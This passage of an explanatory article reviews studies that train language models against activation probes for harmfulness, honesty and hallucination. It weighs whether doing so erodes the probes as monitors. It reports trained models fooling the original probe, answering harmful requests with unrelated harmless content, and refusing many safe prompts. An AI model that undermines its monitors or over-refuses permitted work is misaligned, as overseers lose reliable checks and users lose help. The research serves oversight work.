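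A model can become less useful even while the probe still works. After much longer training with the frozen copy (400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama), the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral and 0.86 for Llama, and harmfulness was still 0.01. But the models responded to harmful requests with long moralizing passages or strings of refusals, and Mistral answered only 40% of the safe prompts and Llama only 58%. Each harmfulness result comes from a single run.

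### Fixed and refitted probes

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, let the gradient pass through the probe. At each step, the model wrote answers, the probe scored the activations at every token, and backpropagation updated the model to lower those scores. A KL penalty kept the model's behaviour on ordinary requests close to the original's. They either kept the probe fixed or refitted it after every model update.

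Fixed probes gave little improvement. The probe's loss fell to zero, but on 100 harmful requests the harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. Refitted probes reduced the harmfulness score much further, and general ability stayed close to the original model's. Fitting a new probe after each update worked about as well as continuing from the old one, so the benefit seems to come from updating the probe as the model changes.

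The less harmful answers were not always good. At most 1% of the responses were explicit refusals. The models often treated a harmful request as a harmless one. For example, one answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers were disrupted text, especially those from Mistral.

Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B for honesty and tested whether its answers under pressure contradicted beliefs it had stated before. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single refitted linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. The answers stayed coherent. A model that sincerely repeats a false belief passes this test, so the score does not measure accuracy.

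Newly fitted linear probes could still detect both properties after training. For harmfulness, their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For honesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. On the questions that measured the improvement in honesty, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.72, but it had been no higher than 0.73 before training.

### Which method is better?

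Libon and colleagues favour a gradient through a continuously refitted probe, while Fel and colleagues favour a reward with no gradient through the score. They disagree less than the word "frozen" suggests, because it refers to different things in their experiments. Libon and colleagues' frozen probe has fixed weights but reads the activations of a model that is still changing. Fel and colleagues freeze the whole model that computes the activations. The poor results with fixed probes are therefore not evidence against using a frozen copy of the model.

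The two papers report mostly consistent results for the tests they have in common. Fel and colleagues also found that a fixed probe with gradients left harmfulness high, at 0.53 to 0.62, and that refitting the probe lowered harmfulness to between 0.05 and 0.07. But the models trained with refitting then answered only 36% to 52% of the safe prompts. The values of 0.16 and 0.19 in the table are higher because they come from versions that still answered at least 80% of those prompts.

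The papers also address different questions about monitoring. The AUROCs that Libon and colleagues report after training are for newly fitted probes. Fel and colleagues got similar values when they refitted theirs, but the original probe performed worse after training. This may not matter to a developer who always refits the monitor, but it will matter to one who relies on a probe already in use.

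The comparison by Fel and colleagues may somewhat favour their own method, because they tried more combinations of settings for it, including different numbers of sampled answers, and the best of many results tends to look good. But settings alone can't explain the result, since the frozen-copy reward kept harmfulness below 0.1 over a wide range of strengths. Its main drawback is that models trained with it refused 14% to 20% of the first set of safe prompts, compared with 2% to 10% for models trained using the probe with gradients. Which method is better depends partly on whether the developers care more about the original probe or about answers to safe requests.

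### Refitting an error monitor

Developers can refit a harmfulness probe by running the old labelled texts through the changed model, saving the new activations and fitting new probe weights to them. This needs no new labels, because whether a text is harmful doesn't depend on which model processes it. Libon and colleagues reused the same 1,500 labelled answers after every update.

The same shortcut works only partly for errors, because an updated model makes different ones. The labels on the old texts stay correct, but those texts don't contain the new errors, so developers need newly labeled answers from the updated model.

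When training on the monitor's score makes the model more accurate, developers have to check more of its new answers to find each error. They should test the old monitor on these answers before replacing it, since it may need only a new threshold.

Fel and colleagues computed their AUROCs by running existing answers through each trained model instead of testing the probes on new answers from that model. The AUROCs therefore don't establish how well a probe would work in use.

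### Hallucination probes as rewards

The experiment by Prasad and colleagues is the closest to error detection. They trained Google's language model Gemma-3-12B to correct false claims in its own long texts. A larger language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced the labels by extracting the claims and checking them with web search.

One monitoring probe located each claim, and a second estimated the probability that the claim was false, with an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it in a separate exchange. Two more probes scored the result, one for withdrawals and one for corrections, and their scores became part of the reward. These reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma during training. Prasad and colleagues never trained the model on the scores of the two monitoring probes.

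The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. This figure has three parts:

- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place;
- 35 points came from inserting the corrections and withdrawals into the text while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the text more accurate;
- 13 points came from repairing the flagged claims themselves.

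Only the first part is a lasting improvement in what the model writes without help. The untrained model also achieved a reduction of roughly 30% when the monitor flagged its claims and its own corrections were inserted into the text. Developers could therefore get about half of the benefit without changing any weights, although inserting corrections changes the rest of the answer.

After the training, Gemma made an average of 63.4 claims per text, compared with 63.6 before, so it had not simply learned to make fewer claims. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, while most other test results hardly changed.

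The monitor's accuracy after training was measured on new texts written by the model, unlike the AUROCs in the harmfulness experiments. With a threshold of 0.7 and no corrections inserted, the monitoring probes had 88% precision and 61% recall. With corrections inserted, they had 85% precision and 56% recall. The recall is modest, but the earlier AUROC of 0.94 doesn't show whether recall fell during training, because that test supplied the boundaries of each claim and used the original model's activations.

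In the version with insertions, the system properly corrected 22% of the errors it caught, withdrew 36%, and mishandled the other 42%. The same language model supplied the training labels and graded the results, so any systematic mistakes it makes could affect both. Prasad and colleagues checked some of its labels by hand.

The reward probes also seem to still work on the trained model. They selected about equally good corrections whether they used its activations or the frozen copy's. This test used one run, and Prasad and colleagues caution that the result might change with more training.

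### Keeping monitors out of training

Some critics think developers should never train on a monitor's reading of a model's internal workings. The essay *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes two of them. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique" and argued that developers should train only on the final output. The essay defends some uses but agrees that the practice deserves its bad reputation.

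The critics worry mainly about models with harmful aims, but their argument also applies to monitors that detect factual errors. A monitor is useful as a check because the model has not been trained to change its score. After such training, a low score is weaker evidence that the answer is right, and the developers may have no better check to replace it.

The other position is to train on some monitors and keep others for evaluation. Libon and colleagues argue from their results against a complete ban, because newly fitted probes still worked. Fel and colleagues agree that the danger is real, since the original probe often failed. They argue for measuring the danger rather than giving up the method, but leave open whether their results hold for the largest models and for longer training.

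If developers were banned from training on a monitor's scores, they would still have to train on something else, such as human ratings or another model's judgment of the text, and these also miss errors. For long factual texts, the alternative that Prasad and colleagues considered was about 90 times as expensive.

Holding back a second monitor works only if it stays accurate when the model is trained on the first. A probe on another layer of the same model may not. Fel and colleagues passed the gradient through a probe at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. A separate network that reads only the text is less exposed to this problem because its weights and activations stay the same, though it can still miss the same errors as the monitor used for training.

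Developers also have to avoid using the held-back monitor in later decisions. If they train ten versions of the model and release the one with the lowest score on that monitor, they have selected for its score, even though they did not train on it. To estimate the chosen version's error rate, they would need to label a new random sample of its answers.
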